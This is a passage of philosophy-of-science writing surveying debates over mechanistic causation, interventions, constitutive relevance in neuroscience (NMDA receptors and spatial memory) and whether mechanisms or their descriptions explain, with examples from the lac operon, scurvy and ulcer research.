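Since 1996 Glennan has held that, above the level of fundamental physics, two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. Flipping a switch causes a light to go on because wires and a bulb connect the two events in the right way. Glennan thus explains causation in terms of mechanisms, whereas most philosophers had assumed that we have to understand causation before we can understand mechanisms.

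Explaining causation by mechanisms looks circular, since a mechanism consists of parts that interact, and to interact is to cause changes. Glennan replied that the parts are usually mechanisms themselves. A signal in one nerve cell causes a signal in the next because a synapse connects them. Vesicles and ion channels interact within the synapse, and each of those interactions depends on a further mechanism with smaller parts. The causal claim at each level is true because of a mechanism at the level below, so no claim depends on itself.

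But the series of mechanisms underlying other mechanisms presumably ends somewhere. Glennan imagined a Newtonian world in which two particles attract each other and no mechanism explains the attraction. Each particle causes the other to accelerate, yet his theory cannot explain what makes this true. Every higher mechanism ultimately depends on basic interactions of this kind, so a critic can argue that the real nature of causation lies in these interactions, which the theory leaves unexplained.

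Glennan had two replies. The first was that his main rivals, who explain causes by what we could change by manipulating them, also rely on causal notions, because manipulating something is a way of causing a change in it. The second was about what makes claims about manipulation true. Flipping the switch at other times gives us evidence that it controls the light, but the claim that it caused the light to go on just now is about this occasion, and Glennan thought that the wiring makes that claim true.

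Psillos (2003), in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion*, had tried to reconcile mechanisms with counterfactuals. As Glennan describes the proposal, laws of nature make the counterfactuals true, and the laws are the generalisations in whatever deductive system best combines simplicity with strength. This is close to Kitcher's best unified system. Glennan objected, much as Salmon's supporters would have, that it makes the truth about one switch depend on facts about the whole universe. He accepted simplicity and strength as evidence that a fundamental generalisation is causal, but denied that they make it causal.

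These replies show that the rival theories are incomplete too, but they do not fill the gap at the bottom level, and Glennan has accepted that his theory leaves out the fundamental cases. That gap matters a great deal to a philosopher who wants to know what causation is in general, but hardly at all to a neuroscientist, since the theory still explains why one nerve cell can affect another.

### Interventions and modularity

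Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, explained causation inside mechanisms by interventions. Let X and Y be two variables, such as a barometer's reading and the occurrence of a storm. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change in X that affects Y, if at all, only by a route that goes through X. It must therefore meet two conditions:

- It is not correlated with other causes of Y, except for those that lie between X and Y.
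- It does not affect Y independently of X.

Lowering the air pressure changes the barometer's reading, but it is not an intervention on the reading, because the pressure also affects the storm by another route. Setting the needle with a random number generator is an intervention, and doing so repeatedly would make the correlation between readings and storms disappear. Interventions can thus distinguish a common cause from a chain in which the needle lowers the pressure. Salmon could not distinguish the two from weather records alone, however many he had.

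According to Woodward, a generalisation that relates X to Y is causal if it is *invariant*, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on X. His example is a block sliding down a slope. The friction on the block is μN, where N is the force pressing the block and the slope together and μ is a number that depends on the two surfaces. This formula is hardly a law of nature, since it is only approximate, it fails when N is very large, and grease or sandpaper can disrupt it. But over a range of changes in N, the friction changes as the formula predicts, so the generalisation is causal. Woodward therefore does not need Hempel's elusive distinction between laws and accidents.

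He also required mechanisms to be *modular*. It must be possible in principle to change how one component behaves without changing how the others behave. If the slope is at an angle φ and g is the strength of gravity, the acceleration of the block is

a = g sin φ − μg cos φ

The first term comes from gravity and the second from friction. With a slope of 30 degrees and μ = 0.3, the block accelerates at about 2.4 metres per second squared. If grease reduces μ to 0.1, the gravity term stays the same, so we can change that one number to get the new acceleration, about 4.1. Making the slope steeper alters both forces, but this does not violate modularity, because the same two rules still describe them. If changing the rule for one part always changed the rule for another, Woodward would suspect that we had divided the mechanism in the wrong places.

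Living things may not meet this standard. When a mutation disables one gene, a cell sometimes makes more use of another, so interfering with one component changes the behaviour of a second. Woodward could treat this compensation as another causal link with its own stable rule. That works if biologists can find the rule, but the more such links they need, the less the system resembles a machine with separate parts. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward agreed with the philosopher John Dupré that many biological systems plausibly fit the mechanistic ideal poorly. The minimal definition of a mechanism does not mention modularity, and Daniel Steel proposed a weaker version of the requirement.

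### How lactose switches on a gene

The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that break down lactose only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how:

1. When there is no lactose, a repressor protein binds to a stretch of the bacterium's DNA called the operator.
2. The repressor stops another protein, RNA polymerase, from copying the genes for the enzymes, so the cell does not make them.
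3. When lactose is present, the cell turns some of it into allolactose, which binds to the repressor and prevents it from blocking the operator.
4. RNA polymerase copies the genes, and the cell makes the enzymes.

Philosophers call this *double prevention*. The repressor would have prevented the copying, and allolactose prevents the repressor from doing so. Biologists call allolactose the "inducer" of the enzymes and have no doubt that it is a cause of their production. Yet no process runs from the allolactose to the enzymes. The allolactose binds to the repressor and contributes nothing else to making the enzymes. RNA polymerase is already in the cell, and the energy and raw materials for the enzymes come from elsewhere.

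Under a theory of conserved quantities, therefore, allolactose cannot count as a cause of the enzymes. A theory of activities does better with the individual steps, since binding and copying are both activities. But Woodward argued that it is hard to infer from these steps that allolactose causes the cell to make enzymes. A series of causes links the two, but when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first does not always cause the third. In an example from Michael McDermott, a dog bites off a man's right forefinger, and the next day the man has to use his left forefinger to press a button that sets off a bomb. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing the button caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion, because he would have set off the bomb anyway.

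The enzymes depend on the allolactose, but the explosion does not depend on the bite. For Woodward, allolactose is a cause because the enzymes depend on it. If an experimenter adds lactose and changes nothing else, the enzymes appear. The relation between the repressor and the genes passes the same test, because bacteria with a mutation that disables the repressor make the enzymes even without lactose.

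Such cases matter in biology because cells control much of what they do by releasing something they had been holding back. Calcium, for example, makes a muscle contract by moving a protein that covers the places where the muscle's filaments attach to each other. Even the sodium channel that Machamer and colleagues described works partly in this way, since the electrical signal only opens the pore, and existing forces drive the sodium in. If removing an obstacle does not produce an effect, then the signal does not produce the flow of sodium.

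Glennan responds by distinguishing two concepts of cause. RNA polymerase helps to produce the enzymes, while allolactose is only causally relevant to them. In his view, production is more fundamental. This position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback in molecular biology. Every cell in a culture may contain the same machinery for copying genes, and biologists explain why some cells are using it on these particular genes by citing the inducer, allolactose.

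Difference-making theories have trouble with a different kind of case. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The window would still have broken without either one of them, so by the simplest test neither stone is a cause. A production theorist can trace each stone to the glass and count both as causes. Woodward's supporters can answer that if we hold back one stone, the breaking depends on the other. That gives the right result, but only by considering a situation that did not occur, which Bogen and Machamer wanted to avoid.

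### Whether difference-making is enough

Psillos later joined Stavros Ioannidis in arguing that a mechanism is nothing more than a network of difference-making relations. In *Mechanistic Causation* (2019), they denied that activities are a basic kind of thing in addition to entities and their properties. On their view, when salt dissolves in water, the dissolving consists of changes in the salt rather than producing them. Water can dissolve salt but not iron because of the properties of the three substances. Psillos and Ioannidis think that once a chemist has described these properties and how they change, no further activity remains to be described.

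Glennan had written in a 2017 book, which Psillos and Ioannidis quote, that this way of thinking "reduces doing to having". To him, properties and relations seemed static, whereas activities involve change. Psillos and Ioannidis replied that bodies attract each other because they *have* mass, and that being attracted by something is a fully dynamic relation.

They also argued, much as Kitcher had against Salmon, that nobody can identify what produced an effect without using counterfactuals. In their version, a canary sings while a ball breaks a window, and the sound waves add a tiny amount of energy to the impact. Glennan tries to avoid the problem by appealing to "actual difference-makers", features of the actual situation on which the outcome depends. But to find out whether the outcome depends on the song, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the canary had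 been silent.

Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson defended production by appealing to scientific practice. Biologists explain a phenomenon by examining one small region, such as a cell membrane. Illari and Williamson concluded that whatever makes the interactions there causal must also be in that region, as powers and activities are, and not in universal laws or other possible worlds. Psillos and Ioannidis answered that the parts of a mechanism can have a definite location even if general laws govern how they interact. Biologists who study energy in cells rely on the laws of thermodynamics, which apply everywhere.

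A production theorist can object that dependence leaves out how the effect comes about. Someone who knows only that production of the enzymes depends on lactose can switch it on and off without knowing how the process works. Psillos and Ioannidis would fill in the intermediate steps, from lactose to allolactose, from allolactose to the repressor, and so on. In *Mechanisms revisited*, Woodward added that information about difference-making can include where and when each step takes place. But each new step is another dependence, so the production theorist can ask again how it comes about. Machamer and colleagues would answer with a verb such as "binds".

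Psillos and Ioannidis describe a mechanism as a causal pathway in the language of the relevant science, so they can use the verb "bind" as biochemists do. They and their opponents could therefore give the same textbook account of lactose and still disagree about whether the binding makes the dependence true or is itself just a pattern of dependence.

The critics of activities are less convincing about what makes a counterfactual true. In 2019 Psillos and Ioannidis suggested that a counterfactual is true because events of one kind are followed by events of another, "which is a causal law". If a causal law is only a regularity, the barometer problem returns, since storms regularly follow drops in the reading but are not caused by them. In *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, they leave the question open, arguing that scientists can discover and use causal pathways without answering it. They compare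 this with Newton, who gave the law of gravity without a mechanism for it, although Leibniz complained that such a force would be "an unreasonable occult quality". The comparison supports their view of scientific method, but it does not show that there was nothing more to find out about gravity. A production theorist will reply that there may also be more to find out about causes.

### Evidence in medicine

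Doctors face a practical version of this dispute when they decide whether a treatment works or a substance causes a disease. In 2007 Federica Russo and Williamson proposed what is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis, that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism linking them. They wanted both kinds of evidence because a correlation may be due to a hidden common cause, and a mechanism may exist but make no overall difference because another mechanism cancels it out.

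The philosopher Paul Thagard studied a case that involved both kinds of evidence. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of most patients with ulcers. Many specialists doubted that it caused the ulcers, partly because they believed bacteria could not survive for long in stomach acid. Researchers then found that the bacterium makes an enzyme that produces ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. Evidence of a difference came from a trial of treatments for the infection, which Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988. Ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of the patients who were still infected, but in only 21 per cent of those who were not.

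The same history gives critics some support, because a mistaken belief about mechanisms made doctors slow to accept a true hypothesis. Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s, rank randomised trials far above reasoning about mechanisms. In one of their standard examples, patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely than others to die. Some drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

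Russo and Williamson never held that a plausible mechanism is enough to establish a cause, so this result does not refute them. Their thesis is more threatened if doctors can establish causes without any evidence of a mechanism. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons improved dramatically, and one was fit for duty after six days. Lind did not know that citrus fruits contain vitamin C, and he still thought damp air was the main cause of scurvy.

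Defenders can reply that the thesis includes the word "normally", and that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. The second reply weakens the thesis considerably, because a large trial that rules out chance and bias is already good evidence that some mechanism links the treatment to the recovery. A trial could then meet both requirements by itself.

Psillos and Ioannidis used scurvy to argue that evidence of a mechanism is just more evidence of difference-making. Lind's experiment had shown that fruit works against the disease, but not which substance in the fruit is responsible. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich discovered that guinea pigs, which unlike most animals cannot make their own vitamin C, also get scurvy. Albert Szent-Györgyi later isolated a substance from citrus fruits and adrenal glands. He and J. L. Svirbely gave it to one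 group of guinea pigs while another group ate boiled food, and only the second group developed scurvy. This experiment identified the substance as vitamin C by comparing two groups, as Lind's had done.

The mechanism of scurvy involves an absence. Enzymes need vitamin C to make collagen, a protein that strengthens skin, gums and bones, and scurvy develops when they lack the vitamin. Scurvy has a mechanism even though a lack of vitamin C cannot push or pull anything.

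One can accept all this and still think that doctors should look for two things. Marchionni and Reijula, in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it for policy?*, argue that no research method or level of description makes evidence mechanistic. They also think that such evidence helps people judge whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another. Scurvy shows what can go wrong without it. People long thought the acid in lemon juice prevented the disease. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C, and its sailors lost much of their protection.

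## Which parts belong to a mechanism, 2007 to the present

An animal has countless parts, but a constitutive explanation of something it does should cite only those that contribute to it. Salmon's theory gave no way to select them, so it could not exclude passing radio waves from an explanation of the pressure in a tyre. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver called the missing relation *constitutive relevance*, which holds between a phenomenon and the working parts of the mechanism responsible for it.

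### How a rat remembers a place

Craver's main example was spatial memory in rodents. Neuroscientists often study it with a test that Richard Morris introduced in 1981. A rat swims in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. At first it finds the platform by chance, but after some training it swims straight there from any side of the pool, guided by what it can see around the room. The explanation has several levels:

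1. The rat learns where the platform is.
2. Its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a map of the surroundings. Many cells there are *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot.
3. Synapses in the hippocampus grow stronger when the cells on both sides are active together, and they stay stronger for hours or longer. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation.
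4. NMDA receptors, proteins in the membrane of the receiving cell, open and let in calcium, which starts the strengthening.

An NMDA receptor lets calcium through only if two things happen together. The first cell must release the neurotransmitter glutamate, which binds to the receptor, and the second cell's voltage must be high enough to drive out a magnesium ion that blocks the receptor's pore.

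Craver defined levels of mechanisms by the relation between a whole and the parts that contribute to its working. These levels are local. An NMDA receptor is at a lower level than the hippocampus in the mechanism of spatial memory, but it is neither higher nor lower than a valve in the rat's heart. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam had divided all of nature into layers, from elementary particles up to social groups. Size does not determine Craver's levels either. A working part cannot be bigger than the whole, but a calcium ion and a receptor thousands of times heavier can work at the same level.

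According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics complain that things at the same mechanistic level need not have anything in common, which defenders accept and even welcome. Other critics think that talk of levels adds nothing to claims about what particular things are made of. They may be right, but that would not settle which of a thing's parts are working parts.

### Why a whole does not act on its own parts

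On Craver's view, learning where the platform is cannot cause the rat's receptors to open, because the opening of the receptors is part of the learning. David Lewis had argued that a cause and its effect must not overlap. For example, saying a whole sentence does not cause a speaker to say its first half.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), applied this principle to a nerve signal, in which a cell's voltage rises and then falls. The signal does not cause its rising phase, since the rising phase is part of it. The rising phase causes the later fall, but it does not cause the signal as a whole, because then it would have to cause itself.

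Scientists still talk about wholes affecting their parts. Craver and Bechtel proposed in 2007 that such talk combines a causal claim with a constitutive one. For example, putting a rat in the pool causes signals that open receptors in its hippocampus, and the opening of those receptors is part of the rat's learning. This analysis still allows causes at higher levels. More training can cause a rat to swim more directly to the platform, because both happen to the whole animal at different times.

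### Mutual manipulability

Craver's test for constitutive relevance came from laboratory practice. Let S be the rat and ψ its learning where the platform is, and let X be its NMDA receptors and φ their opening. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

1. X is part of S;
2. some ideal intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing;
3. some ideal intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

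An ideal intervention is Woodward's kind, a change to one variable that affects another only by way of the first.

Experimenters test the second condition by intervening on a part and observing the effect on the whole. In 1986 Morris and his colleagues infused rats' brains with AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors and prevents long-term potentiation. The rats had trouble learning where the hidden platform was but could still learn to tell two visible platforms apart, so the drug had not simply made them unable to see or swim.

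Experimenters test the third condition by getting the whole animal to do something and observing its parts. For example, rats can learn in a single trial to avoid a dark compartment where they have received a shock. In 2006 Jonathan Whitlock and his colleagues found that some synapses in the hippocampus grew stronger after rats learned this. Recording from place cells while a rat explores is the same kind of experiment.

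The top-down experiment is not enough on its own, because it also picks up mere correlates. For example, blood flow increases in active parts of the brain. But Craver pointed out that preventing the increase would not stop a person from performing the task, so he excluded it from the mechanism. Radio waves passing through a tyre fail both tests, because changing either the waves or the tyre's pressure has no effect on the other.

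The heart is a harder case. Craver did not count a beating heart as a component of a memory mechanism, but it seems to pass both tests, because no animal can remember anything without one and a rat's heart beats faster when the rat swims. A sensible reply is that stopping the heart disrupts everything the rat does, not its memory in particular. However, this reply requires a component's effects to be specific, and the three conditions do not include that requirement.

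The results also depend on how one describes the phenomenon. In 2012 David Bannerman and his colleagues studied mice that lacked NMDA receptors in much of the hippocampus. The mice learned the position of a hidden platform as well as normal mice did. But when two identical markers stood in the pool and only one marked the platform, they often swam to the wrong one, despite knowing where the platform was. These receptors therefore seem to belong to the mechanism for using a spatial memory to make a choice, and perhaps not to the one for storing it. (The drug in the 1986 experiment could also reach other parts of the brain.)

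Some philosophers, including Bechtel, conclude that scientists impose boundaries on mechanisms to suit their purposes. In the realist answer Kaiser describes, scientists choose the phenomenon, but once they have specified it precisely enough, the world determines which parts belong to its mechanism. The mouse experiments fit this answer well, because the researchers chose the two tasks but did not choose what the mice could do without their receptors.

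### An impossible intervention

The main objection to Craver's account concerns the third condition. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argued that nothing can ever meet it. Applied to the rat, their argument runs as follows:

1. The rat's learning cannot change unless at least one of its components changes.
2. So anything that changes the learning also changes some component.
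3. On Woodward's theory, it is then a cause of both changes.
4. There are three possibilities. It affects the component by way of the learning, it affects the learning by way of the component, or it affects each by a separate path.
5. The first two require causation between a whole and its part, which Craver rules out.
6. So it affects the learning and the component by separate paths.
7. But an ideal intervention on the learning may affect the component only by way of the learning.
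8. So no ideal intervention on the learning can change one of its components.

An intervention is "fat-handed" if it affects several variables at once. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, had likewise argued that interventions on a mechanism as a whole are always fat-handed. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch makes certain cells release potassium ions, the cells lose pressure, and the leaf folds. Someone who touches the plant to intervene on the folding therefore also causes the release of potassium.

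If a part must pass Craver's test to be a component, then mechanisms have no components. Craver and colleagues insist that the test was always only a sufficient condition. That makes the conclusion less absurd, but the test still never identifies a component. The dispute arises partly from the wording of the 2007 book. Craver called his conditions sufficient and added that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of manipulation works, which leaves open the status of a part that passes one test and fails the other. Yet he excluded blood flow because it fails the test from below.

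Woodward objects to treating such an intervention as a common cause, because one should be able to adjust the two effects of a common cause separately, and nobody can adjust a whole while holding all its parts fixed. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the label does not matter and that there are two paths as long as the learning is not identical to its components. If one denied this by identifying the learning with the organised activity of all the parts together, changing the learning would simply be changing some of those parts, not a way of affecting them.

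### Why calling the relation causal does not help

The argument fails if wholes and parts can cause changes in each other. The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepted in 2012 that they can. He reasoned that if Woodward's theory is right and the experiments succeed in both directions, then constitutive relevance is a two-way form of causation.

This rescues the test but gives mechanisms a strange structure. Each component would cause the behaviour of the whole, and the whole would cause the behaviour of each component. An ordinary feedback loop takes time, as when a heater warms a room and the warmer air then switches the heater off. Loops between a whole and its parts would operate instantly and connect things that overlap. Few new mechanists have accepted such loops.

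Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on the rat's learning may also act directly on the parts that make up the learning. Top-down experiments then count as interventions again. But as Baumgartner and Gebharter showed, the relaxed theory also implies that the learning causes the receptors to open, which Craver denies. They could block this implication by requiring effects to come later than their causes. But then success in both top-down and bottom-up experiments is no longer evidence of constitution, because a cause that acts separately on the whole and the part would produce the same results.

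### Regularities and unbreakable couplings

Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke adapted J. L. Mackie's analysis of a cause as an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, and did not appeal to interventions. Working NMDA receptors are not sufficient by themselves to give a rat a spatial memory. They may be sufficient together with glutamate, place cells and much else, and the set may no longer be sufficient without them. The set is unnecessary, since ants remember places without a hippocampus.

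This account suits systems with spare parts. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood without the other, so removing one may make no difference. But each kidney belongs to some set of parts that is sufficient for this regulation and contains nothing superfluous.

But the account has difficulty excluding correlates, as Kaiser points out. Suppose that blood flow in a region of the hippocampus increased whenever its synapses grew stronger, and never otherwise. A set that contained the increase in blood flow in place of the stronger synapses would be sufficient too, so the blood flow would count as a component, which is the barometer problem again. The account also relates types of mechanism to types of phenomenon, and is less informative about what happens in a particular rat. According to *Constitutive inference and the problem of a complete variation of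 factors* (2018), the account's method of discovery needs cases in which the factors vary in every combination, which is often impossible when some factors make up others.

Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), turned the impossibility of ideal interventions into a definition. A factor is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

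- The members of the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
- Every cause of the phenomenon under consideration also causes a change in at least one member.
- No member is superfluous, so the second condition would fail if one removed any of them.
- The second condition continues to hold however many further causes one considers.

A barometer's reading and a storm share a cause too, but moving the needle by hand breaks the connection between them. By contrast, nobody can find a way to change what a rat learns without changing some part of its brain. On this account, the best explanation of that unbreakable connection is that the learning consists of what the parts of the brain do. The account is called abductive because "abduction" is another name for inference to the best explanation.

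A drawback of this account is that no single experiment can establish that something is a component. Researchers have to keep looking for a cause that breaks the connection, and conclude from repeated failure that there is none. Even ideal data would fit a model with only common causes, though that model would leave the unbreakable connection unexplained. Someone who does not consider explanatory power a reason to prefer one model over another could accept that model. The account is also far from how neuroscientists describe their work, since Morris seemed to learn something about NMDA receptors by blocking them once.

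### Components as causal intermediates

Harinen, in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018), agreed that experiments from above violate the conditions for ideal interventions, and looked for components on the causal path from a mechanism's input to its output. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), also relied on the fact that a phenomenon takes time, so an earlier stage can affect a component, which can affect a later stage.

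Craver and colleagues developed this approach in 2021. They described a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output. For a trained rat, the input might be its release into the pool, and the output its arrival at the platform. An experimenter intervenes at one stage of the process and observes a later one, so they never have to change a whole in order to change its part. Three results together show that something is a component. The table illustrates them with place cells.

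| Experiment | Required result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the input while inhibiting the component | The output changes or does not occur | Rats with damage to the hippocampus fail to swim straight to the hidden platform |
| Stimulate the component | The output occurs | Mice in a virtual corridor lick for a reward when researchers activate cells that normally fire at the reward's location |
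| Supply the input and check that the output occurs | The component is active | Place cells fire as a rat finds its way |

These examples come from different tasks, and a strict test would use one task throughout. Craver and colleagues also added a matching condition, which requires the component's activity to be of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, in all the experiments. Extreme stimulation of NMDA receptors lets in so much calcium that the cell dies. This would affect a rat's behaviour, but swimming in a pool never stimulates the receptors that strongly, so the experiment would provide no evidence about their role in finding the platform.

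Craver and colleagues treat these experiments as evidence of constitutive relevance and define the relation itself separately. On their account, a component is something *causally between* the input and the output. Reichenbach had tried to define causal betweenness by probabilities. Salmon objected in 1980 that a ball can go into the goal off the referee's head, even though hitting the referee makes a goal less likely. He thought that betweenness also requires a continuous process. Craver and colleagues agree that each stage must help to produce the next, so they face the problem that double prevention poses for theories of production. For example, a rise in voltage opens an NMDA receptor by removing the magnesium that blocks it. They hope that a broader theory of production will cover such cases, but they do not provide one.

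They also accept that their test misses some components. Removing one kidney may have no effect because the other compensates. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the pedals. Pedalling is useless without the bracket, but nobody can drive the bicycle forwards by stimulating it, and pedalling does not change it.

### Replies since 2021

Philosophers of medicine, biology and the mind soon took up the proposal. In the fullest reply, Baumgartner and Casini object first that it abandons Craver's original aim of describing a relation different from causation. Putting a rat in the pool changes the input, and may change the output, but changing how the output depends on the input would require altering the rat's brain. On the new account, they conclude, constitutive explanation is just a kind of causal explanation. This describes the change fairly, but the change is not obviously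 a fault, since Salmon had always treated the constitutive as one aspect of causal explanation.

Their second complaint matters more in practice. Passing the new test is sufficient but not necessary for being part of a mechanism, so something that fails it may still be a part. The test therefore cannot exclude blood flow, as Craver's original test was supposed to do, or show that an explanation cites the wrong parts. Some philosophers have also used it to decide cases of extended cognition, the idea that things outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. This favours those who accept extended cognition, because the test can show that something is a part but cannot show that it isn't.

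Baumgartner and Casini also constructed a case in which all three experiments succeed although no influence passes through the supposed component. The case has two groups of cells, A and B, and three sets of background conditions. The input always activates B.

| Background | When A is active | What brings about the output | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | A and B together | Inhibiting A prevents the output |
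| 2 | Only if an experimenter stimulates it | A alone | Stimulating A brings about the output |
| 3 | When the input occurs | B alone | A is active when the output occurs |

In the first two backgrounds, the input has no effect on A. In the third, A has no effect on the output. Yet an experimenter who performed each experiment in the background where it succeeds would conclude that A is a component. The matching condition does not prevent this, because A is only ever on or off. Requiring the same background for all three experiments would exclude this case, so the definition looks repairable here.

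The bicycle bracket is a more serious problem. If pedalling has no effect on the bracket, the bracket is not causally between pedalling and moving, so by the definition it should not be a component. Craver and colleagues reply in effect that it belongs to an event that lies between them, the turning of the spindle in the bracket. But the movement of the bicycle also depends on gravity and on the friction of the road, which also affect events between pedalling and moving. The obvious way to keep the bracket and exclude gravity is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle. But Craver and colleagues had dropped the requirement that a component be part of some larger object, and counted this as an advantage.

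Baumgartner and Casini avoid the difficulty in their own theory by denying that the bracket is a component, on the ground that nothing that makes the bicycle move also changes the bracket. This seems odd, and the same reasoning might exclude any structure that has to stay the same while a mechanism works, such as the membrane that holds an NMDA receptor in place.

### Doing without constitution

In *Mechanisms in Science: Method or Metaphysics?* (2022), Psillos and Ioannidis describe a mechanism as a causal pathway and argue, more radically, that biologists do not need constitutive mechanisms in addition to causal ones. On this view, NMDA receptors belong to the mechanism of spatial memory because they make a difference somewhere along the pathway from a rat's training to its later swimming. Biologists do not also have to claim that the learning consists of what the receptors and other parts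 do.

For the rat, this picks out much the same parts as causal betweenness does, and a neuroscientist could design the same experiments on either view. Both views also need some way to treat the structures that stay fixed. Craver and colleagues still hold that the intermediate steps together make up the phenomenon, and so are at a lower level. Psillos and Ioannidis can drop this claim, along with the puzzles about how a whole is related to its parts.

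Psillos and Ioannidis's view fits gases less well. The impacts of molecules on the wall of a container together are the pressure, so they do not lie on a pathway that ends in it. The two philosophers could answer that when physicists discovered what pressure is, they were not describing a mechanism. But then one of Salmon's favourite examples of explanation by hidden mechanisms would not, in its constitutive aspect, be an explanation by a mechanism.

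## Whether the mechanism or its description does the explaining, 2005 to the present

The new mechanists agree on most questions about mechanisms, but since 2005 they have disagreed about whether a mechanism is itself an explanation or whether we explain by describing it. For example, "The cut brake line explains the crash" could mean that the damaged brake line is itself the explanation, or that we explain the crash by telling people about the brake line.

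Salmon held that the mechanism itself does the explaining. In 1989 he wrote that explanations "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them", and that the statements we call explanations only report them. He credited this ontic conception to Alberto Coffa. According to *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, Coffa had no interest in the discussion of mechanisms. Coffa was objecting to the role of people's knowledge in Hempel's account of statistical explanation. Most new mechanists sided with Salmon. In 2007 Craver called mechanisms themselves "objective explanations".

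### Explaining as something people do

Bechtel and Abrahamsen rejected this part of Salmon's view. They agreed that mechanisms are real, but held that explaining is a cognitive activity that people carry out using representations such as diagrams, descriptions and equations. One of their arguments used James Watson's incorrect explanation of how cells make proteins, in which amino acids fit into holes in RNA. No cell contains such a mechanism, so his explanation can only have been a representation. They also pointed out that many mechanisms operated long before scientists used them to explain anything.

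Salmon's followers can answer both arguments by saying that what Watson offered as an explanation was not one, and that the real explanation existed for billions of years before anyone found it. Bechtel later added that a cause may no longer exist when we explain its effect. Illari (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation: Integrating the Ontic and Epistemic*, illustrated this with messenger RNA, which a cell usually breaks down soon after using it to make a protein. But every etiological explanation cites something in the past, and the cut brake line still explains the crash after the car has been crushed for scrap.

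A better reason to study representations is that scientists need them. The biochemist Christian de Duve recalled that an experiment on a liver enzyme had unexpectedly failed. He happened to have read two 1946 papers by Albert Claude, and remembered their diagrams of granules from cells clumping together in acid. The diagrams led him to conclude that his enzyme was probably attached to some structure inside the cell. This led him to discover the lysosome, the part of a cell that breaks down waste.

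In a 2007 paper, Cory Wright and Bechtel described explaining as a practice with norms, in which people try to make the world intelligible. An explanation can be right or wrong, clear or confused, but a physical thing such as a brake line cannot. Bechtel wrote in 2008 that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". Craver agreed that mechanisms are neither good nor bad, but took this to show only that the word "explanation" has more than one meaning.

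Wright tried to rule out that reply in 2012. He argued that "explanation" does not mean the same as "cause" or "mechanism", because substituting one of these words for "explanation" makes some true sentences false. On his view, it is loose talk to say that a brake line explains anything. Illari answered that a word can have a second meaning without being interchangeable with another word everywhere. For example, "plant" can mean a factory, but "factory" cannot replace "plant" in a sentence about watering a plant. She also doubted that any argument could force a large group of philosophers to stop using a word in their own way.

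Wright and Van Eck, in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018), gave three arguments against the ontic conception and claimed that it also fits scientific practice poorly. Sheredos, in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, replied that all three arguments assume what they are meant to prove.

Alisa Bokulich proposed a more far-reaching alternative in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), which takes its name from the Greek word for an image. She held that even the explanandum is, in the first instance, a representation of a phenomenon within a particular research programme. For instance, after the same accident, an insurer may want to know why the car left the road and a doctor why the driver broke his neck. Bokulich is right that nobody can explain an event without describing it, and the choice of description affects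 which causes are relevant. But it does not follow that the insurer and the doctor want to explain a description.

### Correct explanations and satisfying ones

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguished four uses of "explain". Suppose that Jon is lecturing on the action potential, the electrical signal that travels along a nerve cell. We can say any of the following:

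- Jon explains the action potential to his students.
- Flows of sodium and potassium ions explain the action potential.
- The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 explain the action potential.
- Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains the action potential. (In this case we would more naturally say that Jon understands it.)

"Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" sounds odd because "explain" would have to mean one thing for Jon and another for the ions. Only in the sense that applies to the ions could something explain the action potential even if nobody ever thought about it. Craver argued that we need this sense to say that some phenomena have explanations nobody has discovered, or that some are too complex for anyone to understand.

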